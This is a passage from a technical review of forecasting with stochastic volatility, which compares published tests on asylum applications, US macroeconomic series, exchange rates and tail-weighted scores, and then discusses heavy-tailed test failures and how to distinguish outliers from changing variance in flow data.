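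The published tables let us partly separate the effect of SV from that of factors, because the best model sometimes has no factors. At six months, SV alone has the best log score in 11 of the 27 countries. It also gives the best CRPS for Sweden, 26.8% below the benchmark, and for Germany, 10.6% below. In France, SV with two factors has the best log score at one month, but SV alone wins at three months with a slightly larger gain. Factors can't explain the gains from SV alone. Models with factors but constant variance everywhere rarely win. One does for Austria on three scores at three or six months, with gains of 8.1% or less.

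The variance seems to account for much of the improvement, at least in the log score. It is unclear how much the factors add in the upper tail, because SV alone almost never scores best there. A table of results for SV without factors in all countries would show how much they add.

### A benchmark that may be too wide

Zens and Bijak say that, for countries with large gains, independent constant-variance models "understate or otherwise misrepresent" the risk of large inflows. A constant-variance forecast can also do worse on upper-tail scores without understating that risk, because it is much too wide.

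France recorded 175 asylum applications in its lowest month, but more than 4,100 in nine months out of ten. The low almost certainly comes from the spring of 2020, when the pandemic stopped most applications across Europe. Unlike the model for sea arrivals, the model for applications has no switch for blocked periods, so a closure and the reopening enter it as two huge innovations.

Suppose ordinary monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2, and applications once fall by a factor of 20 and recover the month after. With those two changes in a window of 113 months, the estimated constant standard deviation is about 0.47. While both stay in the window, the forecast 95% quantile for next month is 2.2 times the current level instead of the correct 1.4 times. The expected pinball loss is 5.7% of the current level under this forecast and 2.5% under the correct one. A model that returned to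 the correct width would cut the loss by 57%, close to the 62% for France, even though the benchmark in this example never understates the risk of a surge. At six months, the cut is 70% in the example and 79% for France.

An SV forecast also widens after a closure, but it narrows again as quiet months go by. This narrowing saves planners from paying for years of empty beds, as they would if they followed the benchmark, but it doesn't help them prepare for surges.

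The log scores fit this account. France, Greece and Spain gained between 1.3 and 1.4 in average log score, and no other country gained more than 0.6. All three had months with applications close to zero. A constant-variance model assigns so little probability to such a collapse that one month can change the average score over 100 forecasts by several tenths.

The prior distribution on the constant variance works in the same direction. Its mean is 1, which is enormous for monthly changes on the log scale. If the log-intensity were directly observable, the estimate after 112 changes would be

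(1.5 + half the sum of squared changes) / 57.5

With a true standard deviation of 0.3, this gives an estimate of 0.34, which does little harm. With 0.15 it gives 0.22, and with 0.1 it gives 0.19, almost twice the true value. The Student-t models for own shocks have the same prior on their scale. The SV models avoid the problem because their prior on the level of the log-variance is vague, which may partly explain why they so often forecast best in calm countries. In the study of sea arrivals, the problem hardly arises because the prior is a third as large, the weekly shocks are larger and the windows are longer.

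The large upper-tail gains are good evidence that a constant variance gives bad quantiles, but they don't reliably show whether the benchmark's forecast distributions were too wide or too narrow. Checking that would require the benchmark's coverage, which Zens and Bijak don't report, although they do report coverage for the winning models.

### Three and six months ahead

The average cut in the 95% pinball loss relative to the benchmark rises from 25% at one month to 29% at three and 32% at six. But the number of countries, out of 27, whose best model has SV own shocks falls as the horizon lengthens, as the table shows.

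| Score | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 26 | 26 | 24 |
| CRPS | 25 | 19 | 13 |
| 95% pinball loss | 20 | 21 | 17 |
| Upper-tail score | 18 | 15 | 12 |

At six months, the model with constant-variance own shocks and Student-t factors has the best CRPS in 11 countries. Part of the reason may be that knowing the current volatility helps less half a year ahead. The CRPS may also put SV at a disadvantage at this range, because a few enormous simulated draws can dominate the score. SV still leads under the log score.

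The forecasts with the best CRPS also become too wide. These are their average coverage figures:

| Horizon | 10% quantile | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10.0% | 49.0% | 90.4% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| 3 months | 7.0% | 47.6% | 93.4% | 96.8% | 98.7% |
| 6 months | 5.4% | 50.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% |

At six months, only 5% of outcomes exceed the 90% quantile, when 10% should. Zens and Bijak suspect that the random walk accumulates variance too quickly and suggest mean reversion as one remedy. *DynCount*, an R package that implements and extends the sea-arrivals models, already offers a mean-reverting log-intensity.

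Excess width can't be the forecasts' only problem, because their 99% quantile is about right. If the forecasts had a normal shape and were simply too wide, so that the 90% quantile covered 95% of outcomes, only about one outcome in 700 would exceed the 99% quantile, but one in 100 does. Real six-month changes seem to include both more moderate outcomes and more extreme ones than a normal forecast allows, even after a correction for width. The evidence is weaker than the total of 2,700 forecasts suggests, because one lasting jump in a country's applications can cause exceedances in six successive six-month forecasts. The 27 or so exceedances may therefore come from only a handful of events.

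### Older tests on UK migration

Before these two studies, the broadest test of migration forecasts for a single country was probably by Bijak and colleagues, who tested 198 combinations of model and data series for UK migration. All the models hold the variance constant, even those that extrapolate the errors of past official projections.

*Evaluation of existing migration forecasting methods and models* (Disney, Wiśniowski and colleagues, 2015), the longer report behind the article, describes forecasts that Bijak and Wiśniowski made in 2010 for seven European countries. These forecasts used autoregressions and random walks with both constant and random variance. The UK comparison left out the random-variance versions, although they were already available.

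Bijak and colleagues cut the series off in 2003, just before the EU's eastward enlargement, and in 2008, at the start of the financial crisis. They then compared the forecasts with data from the ten years after the first cutoff and the five years after the second. Their ratings combine the average percentage error with the coverage of the 50% and 80% intervals.

Some of the failures seem to come from assuming a constant variance. For asylum applications after 2008, a simple autoregression had an average error of 5%, but even its 50% interval contained every outcome. The interval was probably too wide for this calm period because the model's variance reflected large swings in earlier years. An SV forecast might have been narrower, but a few annual outcomes from a single series are weak evidence.

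EU enlargement caused other failures. Immigration from other EU countries rose so much after 2003 that the standard random walk's 80% interval contained none of the next ten outcomes. A changing variance would hardly have helped, because nothing in the earlier data pointed to the enlargement and SV does little to widen an 80% interval. Bijak and colleagues used outside knowledge, scaling up the models' constant term in line with the larger EU population. This markedly reduced the bias of two of the five models but barely improved the random walk.

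## Forecast tests on economic, conflict and epidemic series

Stochastic volatility (SV) improved short-range migration forecasts, and it does the same for most economic series and exchange rates. But in the economic tests, much of the gain comes from narrowing forecasts that were too wide, and the narrower forecasts did badly when the 2007–09 recession began. These tests don't cover conflict deaths, epidemic cases or integer price changes, which are counts and raise separate problems.

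### US forecasts after a fall in volatility

In *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, Todd Clark (2009) forecast US output growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate, a short-term interest rate set by central bank policy. (Peter Clark wrote the study of cotton prices.) Because statistical agencies revise output and price figures for years, Todd Clark gave each model only the figures available at the time of the forecast. The test covers 95 quarters, from early 1985 to the third quarter of 2008. In the stochastic volatility models, the log-variance follows a random walk.

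The simplest models forecast each series from its own past values. The table shows how often the outcome one quarter ahead fell inside the 70% forecast interval, and how much stochastic volatility (SV) changed the root mean square error (RMSE) of the central forecast.

| Series | Inside 70% interval, constant variance | Inside 70% interval, SV | Change in RMSE with SV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 94.7% | 71.6% | +2.3% |
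| Unemployment | 88.4% | 68.4% | −0.4% |
| Inflation | 86.3% | 65.3% | +0.2% |
| Federal funds rate | 94.7% | 72.6% | −10.4% |

With 95 outcomes, the measured coverage of a correct 70% interval has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. All four coverage rates for the stochastic volatility (SV) model are within one standard error of 70%, while all four for the constant-variance model are more than three standard errors above it. Except for the federal funds rate, the central forecasts were about equally accurate, so SV's advantage is in the width of its intervals.

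The constant-variance intervals were too wide because US economic volatility fell sharply in the mid-1980s, a change economists call the Great Moderation. A model that estimates one variance from data since 1961 averages the turbulent 1970s with the calm that followed. Clark also expressed each outcome in standard deviations of its forecast. The variance of these values should be 1 if the forecasts are right. It was between 0.83 and 1.07 with SV, but only 0.27 to 0.48 with constant variance, which means those forecast distributions were 1.4 to 1.9 times too wide.

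This is good evidence that the variance changed, but weak evidence about extremes. A correct forecast would have only about one outcome in 95 above its 99% quantile, and a 70% interval can have the right coverage even if the tails are badly wrong.

A simpler remedy for an outdated variance is to drop old data. Clark tried this with a vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts several series jointly from their recent values. Limiting the constant-variance VAR to the latest 20 years improved its one-quarter-ahead log score, but only by about a sixth as much as adding stochastic volatility did. For inflation, the shorter window alone brought coverage close to its target, with 73.7% of outcomes inside the 70% interval.

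Clark then tested whether SV improved the log score of the 20-year VAR. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally accurate. It was below 0.001 at one quarter, 0.02 at two quarters, 0.39 at one year and 0.11 at two years. The evidence for SV is much stronger at short horizons.

### Better distributions and better central forecasts

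Clark and Ravazzolo (2012), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models with Alternative Specifications*, extended the US test to mid-2011 and compared more kinds of changing variance. They used a three-month Treasury bill rate instead of the federal funds rate. The table shows how adding SV to their constant-variance models changed forecast accuracy one quarter ahead. Negative changes in RMSE and CRPS, and positive changes in the log score, are improvements.

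| Series | RMSE, one series | CRPS, one series | Log score, one series | RMSE, VAR | CRPS, VAR | Log score, VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | +1.0% | −10.9% | +0.200 | −10.4% | −13.6% | +0.193 |
| Inflation | −2.3% | −12.7% | +0.156 | −3.4% | −4.6% | +0.075 |
| Unemployment | −0.5% | −2.4% | +0.046 | −3.3% | −7.8% | +0.162 |
| Interest rate | −2.3% | −6.4% | +0.096 | −6.7% | −17.8% | +0.284 |

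In the single-series model of output, SV made the central forecast slightly worse but cut the CRPS by 11%, so the gain came entirely from a better spread. In the VAR, SV also made the central forecast of output 10% more accurate, which probably accounts for most of the 14% fall in the CRPS.

SV can improve central forecasts because it gives turbulent quarters less weight in estimating the coefficients, as it did in the population series for England and Wales. Better estimates can help a VAR more than the single-series models, because a VAR with four series and four lags has 17 coefficients in each equation and the single-series models have only three or five. Since a better central forecast can also improve the CRPS or log score, a better score isn't by itself evidence that SV improved the tails.

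Letting the variance change doesn't always help. In the VARs, GARCH had worse log scores than constant variance for inflation, unemployment and the interest rate. In the single-series models, GARCH beat constant variance for all four series and beat SV for unemployment and the interest rate. For the interest rate, the gain was 0.373 with GARCH and 0.096 with SV. Clark and Ravazzolo conclude that SV dominates the alternatives, which is true of the VARs at short horizons but too strong for the single-series models.

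A VAR with heavy-tailed shocks but no SV was clearly less accurate than the SV model, and adding Student-t shocks to SV brought no consistent gain. This agrees with the results for sea arrivals in Italy, where Student-t shocks gave only about a quarter of the improvement that SV did. In both cases, letting the chance of large shocks vary over time improved forecasts more than allowing for them equally in every period.

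### The start of the 2007–09 recession

SV forecasts are narrow after a calm spell, so they can do badly when the calm ends. The next table shows the log-score gain from adding SV to the VAR, first for outcomes up to the end of 2007 and then for the full period.

| Series | 1 quarter ahead, to 2007 | 1 quarter ahead, to mid-2011 | 8 quarters ahead, to 2007 | 8 quarters ahead, to mid-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
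| Output growth | 0.222 | 0.193 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| Inflation | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.152 | 0.138 |
| Unemployment | 0.187 | 0.162 | −0.065 | −0.707 |
| Interest rate | 0.316 | 0.284 | −0.261 | −0.403 |

The recession hardly changed the average scores for forecasts made one quarter ahead. Clark and Ravazzolo found that the constant-variance VAR scored better for a few quarters, because data from the turbulent decades kept its forecasts wide, but SV scored better again once its estimated volatility rose. A forecast made two years ahead can't adjust this way, and the recession turned SV's small loss for unemployment into a large one.

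Part of the problem was that the log-variance followed a random walk, so after twenty calm years the model's median forecast was for calm to continue. When Clark and Ravazzolo made the log-variance mean-reverting, with a persistence of about 0.9 a quarter, the eight-quarter loss shrank from 0.707 to 0.120 for unemployment and from 0.403 to 0.109 for the interest rate. But the small gains for output and inflation shrank too, to 0.004 and 0.044. The forecasts from England and Wales involved the same choice between expecting calm to last and expecting turbulence to return.

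Results for British output show how much a few quarters can matter. In single-series forecasts eight quarters ahead, SV led constant variance by an average of 0.272 points up to 2007, but trails by 2.871 when the 2008–10 outcomes are included. There are about 65 outcomes before 2008 and only 12 after, so SV's deficit over those 12 quarters must have averaged about 20 points a quarter, though a few of the worst quarters may account for most of it. If the SV forecasts were normal, an average deficit this large implies that at least one outcome was six or more standard deviations from the centre of its forecast.

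The published scores exaggerate how poorly stochastic volatility (SV) forecasts extremes. Clark's study and that of Clark and Ravazzolo both computed the log score from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as each forecast, which discards the heavy tail that SV adds. For an outcome five standard deviations from the centre, the two-state distribution with a kurtosis of 6 gives a density about 480 times that of the normal, a difference of 6.2 in log score. The exact SV forecasts would probably have lost far less in 2008–10, though they would still have been too narrow.

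Clark and Ravazzolo found that the British results were closer to the American ones under the CRPS, which uses the full forecast distribution and depends less on a single outcome. In the US, adding SV to the VAR lowered the eight-quarter-ahead CRPS by 7% for output and 11% for inflation, left it unchanged for unemployment and raised it by 6% for the interest rate.

### Exchange rates

Daily exchange rates provide many more forecasts. Kastner compared constant variance, GARCH and SV on the price of the euro in 22 currencies. Kastner used the first 1,000 days only to fit the models, then forecast one day ahead from December 2003 to April 2012, about 2,100 times for each currency. Kastner computed the log scores from the exact forecast distributions, without the normal approximation.

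The stochastic volatility (SV) model had the highest total log score for every currency, followed by GARCH and then the constant-variance model. For the US dollar, SV scored 176.5 points higher than constant variance and 10.2 higher than GARCH. Its lead over constant variance ranged from 137 points for the Canadian dollar to 1,108 for the Swiss franc, and its lead over GARCH ranged from 7 points for the Canadian dollar to 131 for the Romanian leu.

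Most of SV's gain came from letting the variance change over time, which GARCH also does. GARCH achieved at least 82% of that gain for every currency except the Danish krone, which is pegged closely to the euro. For the krone, it achieved 64%. The GARCH model had normal shocks, and its residuals for the dollar still had visibly heavy tails, so Student-t shocks might have closed some of the remaining gap, as they did for the Stockholm shares.

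All three models forecast a price close to yesterday's, so the gains come from the spread rather than the central forecast. For the dollar, the gains came both in the calm before the financial crisis and during the crisis. In early 2009, SV's 98% intervals were about twice as wide as the constant-variance model's. The dollar results are closer to what a planner wants from SV than the US economic results are, because the forecasts widened when risk was high as well as narrowing when it was low.

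The 22 comparisons are not independent, because every price involves the euro and the same crisis affected all of them. Kastner calls the exercise "somewhat anecdotal" and recommends testing on other data and against more competitors. Still, the ranking is very consistent, and the leads over constant variance are large.

### Scores that emphasize the tails

Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, forecast US output growth, inflation and the gap between corporate and government bond yields. Their data run from 1875 to 2023, and their forecasts start in 1975 and look up to eight quarters ahead. They scored the forecasts with versions of the log score and the CRPS that give more weight to the tails.

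All three models in the test have stochastic volatility (SV), so the test can't show whether SV forecasts the tails better than a constant variance. It was meant to show whether it helps to allow for skewness, where large rises and large falls have different probabilities, and to let that skewness change over time. The SV models for flows have symmetric innovations and don't allow for skewness, which could matter for a migration route where surges and collapses have different causes.

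For US inflation, adding skewness cut the tail-weighted CRPS by 8% to 18% compared with stochastic volatility alone, but improved the tail-weighted log score by at most 1.3%. For output, the tail-weighted log score improved one quarter ahead but worsened at each of the seven longer horizons, by up to 162%. Skewness also lowered the RMSE of the output forecasts by 3% to 4% at most horizons, so it can improve the central forecast while worsening the tail score.

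A few quarters can dominate tail scores even more than they dominate ordinary scores. Over the five quarters of the Covid-19 period, the full model gained 1,108 points on one rival in cumulative log score for output, or about 222 points a quarter. In an unweighted log score, 222 points would mean a density about 10⁹⁶ times as high. A gap this large mainly shows that the rival model assigned almost no probability to what happened.

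Weighting can also reward the wrong forecast. The weighted log score of Amisano and Giacomini, which Ferreira and colleagues cite, multiplies the ordinary log score by a weight that depends on the outcome. If only extreme outcomes count, forecasters improve their expected score by exaggerating the probability of extremes, since ordinary outcomes don't affect the score. The weighted CRPS doesn't have this fault, so its results are more informative here.

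### Why heavy tails break the usual test

Economists commonly use the Diebold–Mariano test to decide whether one forecast is better than another. They subtract one forecast's loss from the other's in each period, divide the average difference by its estimated standard error, and compare the result with a normal distribution. If the ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96, they reject equal accuracy at the 5% level. When the forecasts are equally accurate, this should happen only 5% of the time.

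The 5% error rate of a standard test of equal forecast accuracy comes from the central limit theorem, which in its usual form requires the loss differences to have a finite variance. In simulations with infinite variance, *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) finds that a nominal 5% test rejects a true hypothesis of equal accuracy up to 70% of the time, and that a longer sample doesn't help.

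Suppose, for example, that in an average run of 200 weeks, forecast A's loss is 1 lower than B's in 199 weeks and 199 higher in the other. The two forecasts are equally good in the long run, but a test of 100 weeks has a 61% chance of including no bad week for A. In that case A looks better every week, the estimated standard error is close to zero, and the test result favors A with near certainty.

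In this example, a test of several thousand weeks would include enough bad weeks to correct the error. If losses had a power-law tail with an exponent below 2, a test of that length wouldn't be enough, because any sample would miss larger and rarer losses. The average difference and its estimated standard error would also depend on the same few extreme values, so their ratio wouldn't approach a normal distribution.

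The error depends on which forecast has the extreme losses. Frederiksen and colleagues derive the average of the test ratio in long samples for one class of processes. If the loss differences are independent and all the extremes are on one side, the average should be zero but is −0.76 for a power of 1.5 and −2.7 for a power of 1.2. The second average is already beyond the critical value. If extremes are equally likely on both sides, the average is zero.

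A forecast's score can have infinite variance even when the forecast error has finite variance, because some scores make tails heavier. For example, if the error has a power-law tail with exponent 3, the squared error has exponent 1.5 and therefore infinite variance.

Frederiksen and colleagues study a remedy that replaces the normal critical values with values taken from the data. They compute the same ratio for every run of consecutive periods of a fixed length, and use the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these ratios as the new limits. They set the run length to 1.5 times the square root of the sample size, so 250 weekly forecasts give 228 overlapping runs of 23 weeks. Only about ten of those runs fit without overlapping, so the new limits are rough for records of this length.

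The corrected test changed the conclusions for emerging-market exchange rates. Frederiksen and colleagues used the pinball loss to compare forecasts of extreme quantiles. One GARCH-based model was significantly better than each of nine competitors under the standard test. But the simple forecasts, which take the quantile from a rolling window of recent data, were not significantly worse than any of the GARCH-based or score-driven models under the corrected test.

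The simple forecasts may still be worse, since a test with wider limits also misses more real differences. The result weakens the case for an elaborate model of the variance, but not the case for letting the variance change, because a rolling window also adapts. It drops old observations, so its quantiles widen after turbulence and narrow after calm.

### Which comparisons the failure puts in doubt

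The p-values in Todd Clark's study are the most vulnerable to heavy tails. He used the Diebold–Mariano test for squared errors and a test of the same form for log scores. He computed the log scores with a normal approximation to the forecast distribution, so the difference between two scores grows with the square of the error and can have a much heavier tail than the series itself. His sample also ends in the third quarter of 2008, before the worst of the recession. A few later outcomes can reverse a ranking, as happened with the British output forecasts, where SV had a comfortable lead at eight quarters up to 2007 and then lost it over 12 outcomes.

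A sample of 95 quarters is too short to tell whether US output has a tail heavy enough for infinite variance. If the normal stochastic volatility model is right, all moments of the shocks are finite and the test works in very long samples. But if kurtosis is high, 95 quarters may be too few for the test to work.

Clark's coverage results are much more reliable because each outcome counts only as inside or outside the interval, so a single extreme quarter can't dominate the average. The finding that constant-variance intervals were too wide between 1985 and 2008 therefore still holds.

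Under the CRPS and the pinball loss, the difference between two forecasts' scores can't exceed a limit set by how far apart the forecasts are, however extreme the outcome. Heavy tails can still affect that difference through the forecasts, for example when a GARCH quantile jumps after a huge shock and a rolling-window quantile barely moves. Asylum forecasts carry a similar risk, because the first few months after a border closure can account for much of a country's average loss.

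Kastner didn't use a Diebold–Mariano test, but any error in the comparison probably understates SV's lead. The constant-variance forecast usually has the larger loss on an extreme day, because its normal distribution gives the outcome almost no probability, so a sample with too few such days would make SV's lead look too small. The same should hold in most series with frequent observations, where SV's estimated variance can adjust within days or weeks. It doesn't hold for long forecasts made in a calm period, when SV's forecast is the narrower of the two.

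Ferreira and colleagues' significance levels also call for caution. The standard form of the test they used, Giacomini and White's, relies on finite variance too, and the Covid-19 quarters contributed enormous differences.

### Conflict deaths, epidemic cases and price changes

None of these results shows whether modelling changing variance would improve forecasts of conflict deaths, epidemic cases or price changes in whole ticks. A fair comparison on such data has to distinguish changing dispersion from several things that resemble it.

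The variance of a count usually rises with its mean. Many count models use the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is μ + μ²/r for a mean μ and a fixed dispersion parameter r. With r = 4, the standard deviation is 51 at a mean of 100 and about 5,000 at a mean of 10,000. The forecast therefore becomes about a hundred times wider as an outbreak grows, although its relative spread hardly changes and r stays the same. To test for stochastic volatility, a forecaster would have to compare this model with one in which r, or the variance of shocks to the log-intensity, changes over time.

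Epidemic growth also tends to persist. If cases grow by 30% a week for eight weeks, a random walk without a trend treats each week's growth as a new shock of 0.26 on the log scale. An SV version would estimate higher volatility, widen its forecast in both directions and probably beat the constant-variance version. But a model with a persistent growth rate might forecast the rise and leave only small shocks. Both models in the comparison therefore need to account for growth reasonably well, or SV will score better just because its wider forecasts compensate for a poor central forecast.

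In conflict data, one attack can raise a month's deaths from ten to hundreds. If the count returns to ten the next month, a random-walk intensity needs two huge innovations to follow the series, one up and one down. Many places also have no deaths in most months, and at such low counts Poisson noise hides changes in the variance of the intensity.

Price changes over a few seconds are small positive or negative whole numbers, and many are zero. Trading is usually busiest near the opening and the close, so a fixed daily pattern could explain part of any gain from stochastic volatility, as the calendar might for arrivals in the Mediterranean. A useful benchmark would let the variance depend only on the time of day.

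## Telling a built-in heavy tail from outliers

Zens and Bijak call occasional extremes in sea crossings "a structural feature of irregular migration processes" and conclude that planners should not treat them as "unexpected outliers". If past surges came from the same process as ordinary weeks, a forecaster should keep them in the data and expect more surges. If they came from miscounts or from events that won't happen again, keeping them makes the forecast too wide.

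Evidence for a built-in heavy tail has to come from large weekly changes, because a record count can build up from ordinary ones. Italy's highest week, with 15,694 arrivals in late August 2016, was 18 times the median week, or 2.9 higher on the log scale. A random walk on that scale whose weekly changes have a constant standard deviation (SD) of 0.2 has an SD of 1.44 over a year, so it could move that far without one unusual shock.

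The claim holds only if the large changes are real arrivals rather than data errors, come in turbulent spells, and are unsurprising under a forecast that allows for such spells. Carnero, Peña and Ruiz note in *Outliers and conditional autoregressive heteroscedasticity in time series* that analysts can confuse outliers with a changing variance, because both produce excess kurtosis and correlated squared changes. However, outliers come from unexpected events, while a changing variance is partly predictable.

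Student-t innovations complicate this because they give a built-in heavy tail without clustering. Such a process is very hard to tell from normal innovations with an occasional outlier. The wild weeks in the mixture of two normals described earlier could likewise be part of the process or outliers from outside it. In that case, a forecaster can see from the data how often large changes occurred, but needs to know something about their causes to judge whether that rate will continue.

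### What each kind of event does to later observations

Suppose a flow of 1,000 people a week suddenly triples. The table leaves out the ordinary weekly variation.

| Event | Counts before, during and after | Large changes in the logarithm | Size of later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 1,000, 3,000, 1,000 | +1.10, then −1.10 | As before |
| One-off innovation | 1,000, 3,000, 3,000 | +1.10 | As before |
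| Level shift | 1,000, 3,000, 3,000 | +1.10 | As before |
| Variance break | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | None at the time | Larger or smaller from then on |

An additive outlier, such as a typing error, changes one observation but not the underlying process. A one-off innovation is an unusually large shock to the process, and it affects later weeks as any other shock does. If the log-intensity returns to an average with a persistence of 0.9 a week, 35% of the shock remains after ten weeks, whereas a level shift remains in full. In a random walk every shock remains in full, so a one-off innovation and a level shift look the same.

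Additive outliers are especially awkward when studying changes, because one wrong count produces two large changes in a row. Carnero, Peña and Ruiz (2006) make the same point about share prices in *Effects of Outliers on the Identification and Estimation of GARCH Models*. A price that moves for one period and then goes back produces two consecutive outliers in the returns, while a permanent move produces one.

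One bad record can also disturb forecasts for months. In the earlier GARCH example (ω = 0.002, α = 0.1, β = 0.85), suppose the SD is at its usual 0.2 when a clerk enters 2,700 instead of 1,000. The logarithm of the recorded flow rises by 1 that week and falls by 1 the next. The model's forecast SD rises to 0.37 and then to 0.47, although the true flow has not changed. About half of the excess variance remains three months later.

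### Step 1: check the records and the blocked weeks

The forecaster should start with the largest changes and look up what caused them. Late registration is a common problem in administrative data. If an office records 500 of one week's 1,000 arrivals a week late, the counts run 1,000, 500, 1,500, 1,000, and the log changes are −0.69, +1.10 and −0.41. These changes add up to zero, which is typical of timing errors.

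Reversals are a useful clue even without the original records. Under stochastic volatility (SV), large changes cluster but their signs are independent, so a large rise is equally likely to be followed by another large rise or a large fall. If a series has ten pairs of consecutive large changes and the second change reverses the first in nine of them, the probability of at least that many reversals under SV is about 1%. Errors in individual weeks would explain the pattern much better.

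Blocked weeks need the same care. Zens and Bijak simulated 400-week series in which each week had a 10% chance of being blocked, and fitted three models to them. The first had constant variance and treated every zero as a sign of low intensity. The other two had a switch for blocked weeks, one with constant variance and one with SV.

The innovations in one simulated series had a constant log-variance of −2.5, which corresponds to an SD of 0.29. Both models with the switch recovered it, though the SV model had somewhat wider intervals because it has more to estimate. The model without the switch severely overestimated the variance. As a rough illustration, if the usual count is 100 and the fitted intensity falls to 1 in blocked weeks, each isolated blockage adds two changes of 4.6 in the log intensity. Forty blocked weeks, most of them isolated, would add around 70 such changes and raise the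 estimated SD from 0.29 to nearly 2.

In another simulated series, the log-variance rose from −2.5 to 0 and came back down, so the SD went from 0.29 to 1 and back. The SV model's 90% intervals contained the true log-variance throughout. The model without the switch did worst again.

In these simulations, the SV model didn't estimate a changing variance when the variance was constant, and with a switch, blocked weeks didn't distort its results. But the variance changed twelvefold when it did change, which is easy to detect. Neither series contained Student-t shocks, miscounts of positive weeks or a lasting break, so the simulations can't show whether SV can be told apart from those.

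In the real data, the switch was clearly useful in Italy, where 3.8% of weeks had no arrivals and the model classified practically all of them as blocked. On the English Channel, it attributed most zeros before 2019 to low intensity and most later ones to blockages. Discarding the early Channel zeros as outliers would lose information about how small the flow was.

### Step 2: test whether large changes cluster

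To measure clustering, the forecaster squares each log change and calculates the correlation between one week's squared change and the next week's. Squaring removes the direction of the changes, so the correlation measures whether big moves follow big moves. Zens and Bijak plot log changes only where both weeks have arrivals, and the test needs the same restriction.

In the two-state example, the innovation variance is 0.5 in calm weeks and 3 in turbulent ones, and the correlation between successive variances is 0.875. The variances have a variance of 1. The squared changes are much noisier, with a variance of 5, because a small change can easily occur in a turbulent week. The correlation between successive squared changes is therefore 0.875/5 = 0.175. If the same changes came in random order, this correlation would be 0.

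With 250 weeks, the standard error of this correlation is about 0.06 (one divided by the square root of 250), so 0.175 is nearly three standard errors above zero. Using several lags helps a lot when the spells last. The first ten correlations in the example add up to 1.03, which is more than five times the standard error of about 0.2 that their sum would have if the order were random.

These standard errors rely on large-sample theory, which can fail when tails are very heavy. In *Is it really long memory we see in financial returns?*, Mikosch and Stărică warn that if the fourth moment is infinite, squared returns have no true correlation to estimate, and the sample correlations don't converge as the record grows. Absolute changes are safer than squares, and in the two-state example they show the dependence at least as clearly, with a lag-one correlation of 0.20.

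A shuffle test avoids the formula. The forecaster puts the observed changes in random order, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this, say, 999 times. If 12 of the shuffled series have a correlation at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. Every shuffled series contains the same changes, including the extreme ones, so they all have the same kurtosis. A low p-value is evidence against any model with independent innovations, whether normal, Student-t or a mixture.

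The shuffle can also account for seasons. Changes in the Mediterranean are smaller in summer than in winter, and this alone makes large changes cluster. If the forecaster shuffles only within calendar months, so that January changes swap only with other January changes, the shuffled series keep the seasonal pattern. Any clustering beyond what the shuffled series show needs another explanation.

#### How outliers fool the test

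A single enormous change hides clustering. If its size is x, it contributes x⁴ to the variance of the squared changes, but its products with its ordinary neighbours grow only as x². The correlation between squared changes therefore goes to zero at every lag as x increases. Two enormous changes of size x in a row make the changes look clustered. They contribute 2x⁴ to the variance and one product of x⁴, so the correlation at lag one goes to 1/2. With three in a row, it goes to 2/3 at lag one and 1/3 at lag two. Carnero and colleagues prove these limits and show that they hold whether or not the true variance changes.

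They then simulated 1,000 series of independent normal values at each of three lengths, put outliers in the middle, and ran a standard test that combines the first 20 correlations of the squares. The test should give a false alarm 5% of the time. One outlier of more than 8 SD eliminated false alarms in series of 500 or 1,000 values, while two consecutive outliers of only 5 SD almost always caused one, even in series of 5,000.

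They also simulated GARCH series, whose variance does change over time. One outlier of more than about 10 SD made the test nearly useless at lengths of 500 and 1,000. At a length of 5,000, the test began to suffer at about 13 SD. An isolated outlier therefore has to be very large to hide real clustering, even though a pair of moderate outliers can create a false appearance of it.

This is a problem for flow data, because one miscounted week produces such a pair. If weekly log changes have an SD of 0.2, a 5 SD outlier is a log change of 1, which means a week recorded at about 2.7 times its true value. One such week in a decade could be enough for the standard test to indicate a changing variance.

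The false pattern looks different from the real one. The table gives the correlation of squared changes at four lags. Every process in it has a kurtosis of 6, except those in the two rows with outliers.

| Source of the large changes | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 4 | Lag 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state variance, correlation 0.875 | 0.175 | 0.153 | 0.117 | 0.053 |
| SV, persistence 0.95 | 0.186 | 0.174 | 0.152 | 0.103 |
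| Student-t, six degrees of freedom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One huge additive outlier in the flow | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One huge permanent jump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance break after 200 of 250 weeks | 0.196 | 0.192 | 0.183 | 0.158 |

A high first correlation with later ones near zero is typical of an additive outlier. Carnero and colleagues advise removing the suspected outliers and recomputing the correlations. If the variance is constant, the first correlation should disappear. If the variance changes over time, the first correlation should fall and the later ones should rise, because the outliers no longer hide them.

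The unsquared changes also help tell the two apart. Their lag-one autocorrelation is zero under stochastic volatility, but a huge additive outlier brings it close to −0.5 because the second change undoes the first.

Poisson noise produces a weaker version of the same pattern. High noise this week raises this week's log change and lowers next week's. At an expected count of 25, with innovations of constant SD 0.2, successive changes have a correlation of about −0.33, and their squares have a correlation of about 0.11. Both correlations are zero at lag two, and at an expected count of 1,000 the effect is negligible at any lag. So on a small route, only correlations from lag two onwards are evidence of a changing variance.

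Some tests are designed to resist outliers automatically. Carnero and colleagues studied one by Van Dijk, Franses and Lucas that gives large values little or no weight. Its false alarm rate stayed near 5% in series of 500 and 1,000 observations, whatever the size of the outlier, but was about 9% in series of 5,000. It was also less likely than the standard test to detect real clustering when the outlier was smaller than about 5 SD. Large changes are the best evidence of turbulence, so any method that ignores them will miss some of it.

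### Step 3: divide each change by its forecast standard deviation

If turbulent spells explain the large changes, dividing each change by the standard deviation (SD) forecast the week before should give values that look normally distributed. A log change of 1 is five SDs if the forecast SD was 0.2, but only two if the flow was already turbulent and the forecast SD was 0.5.

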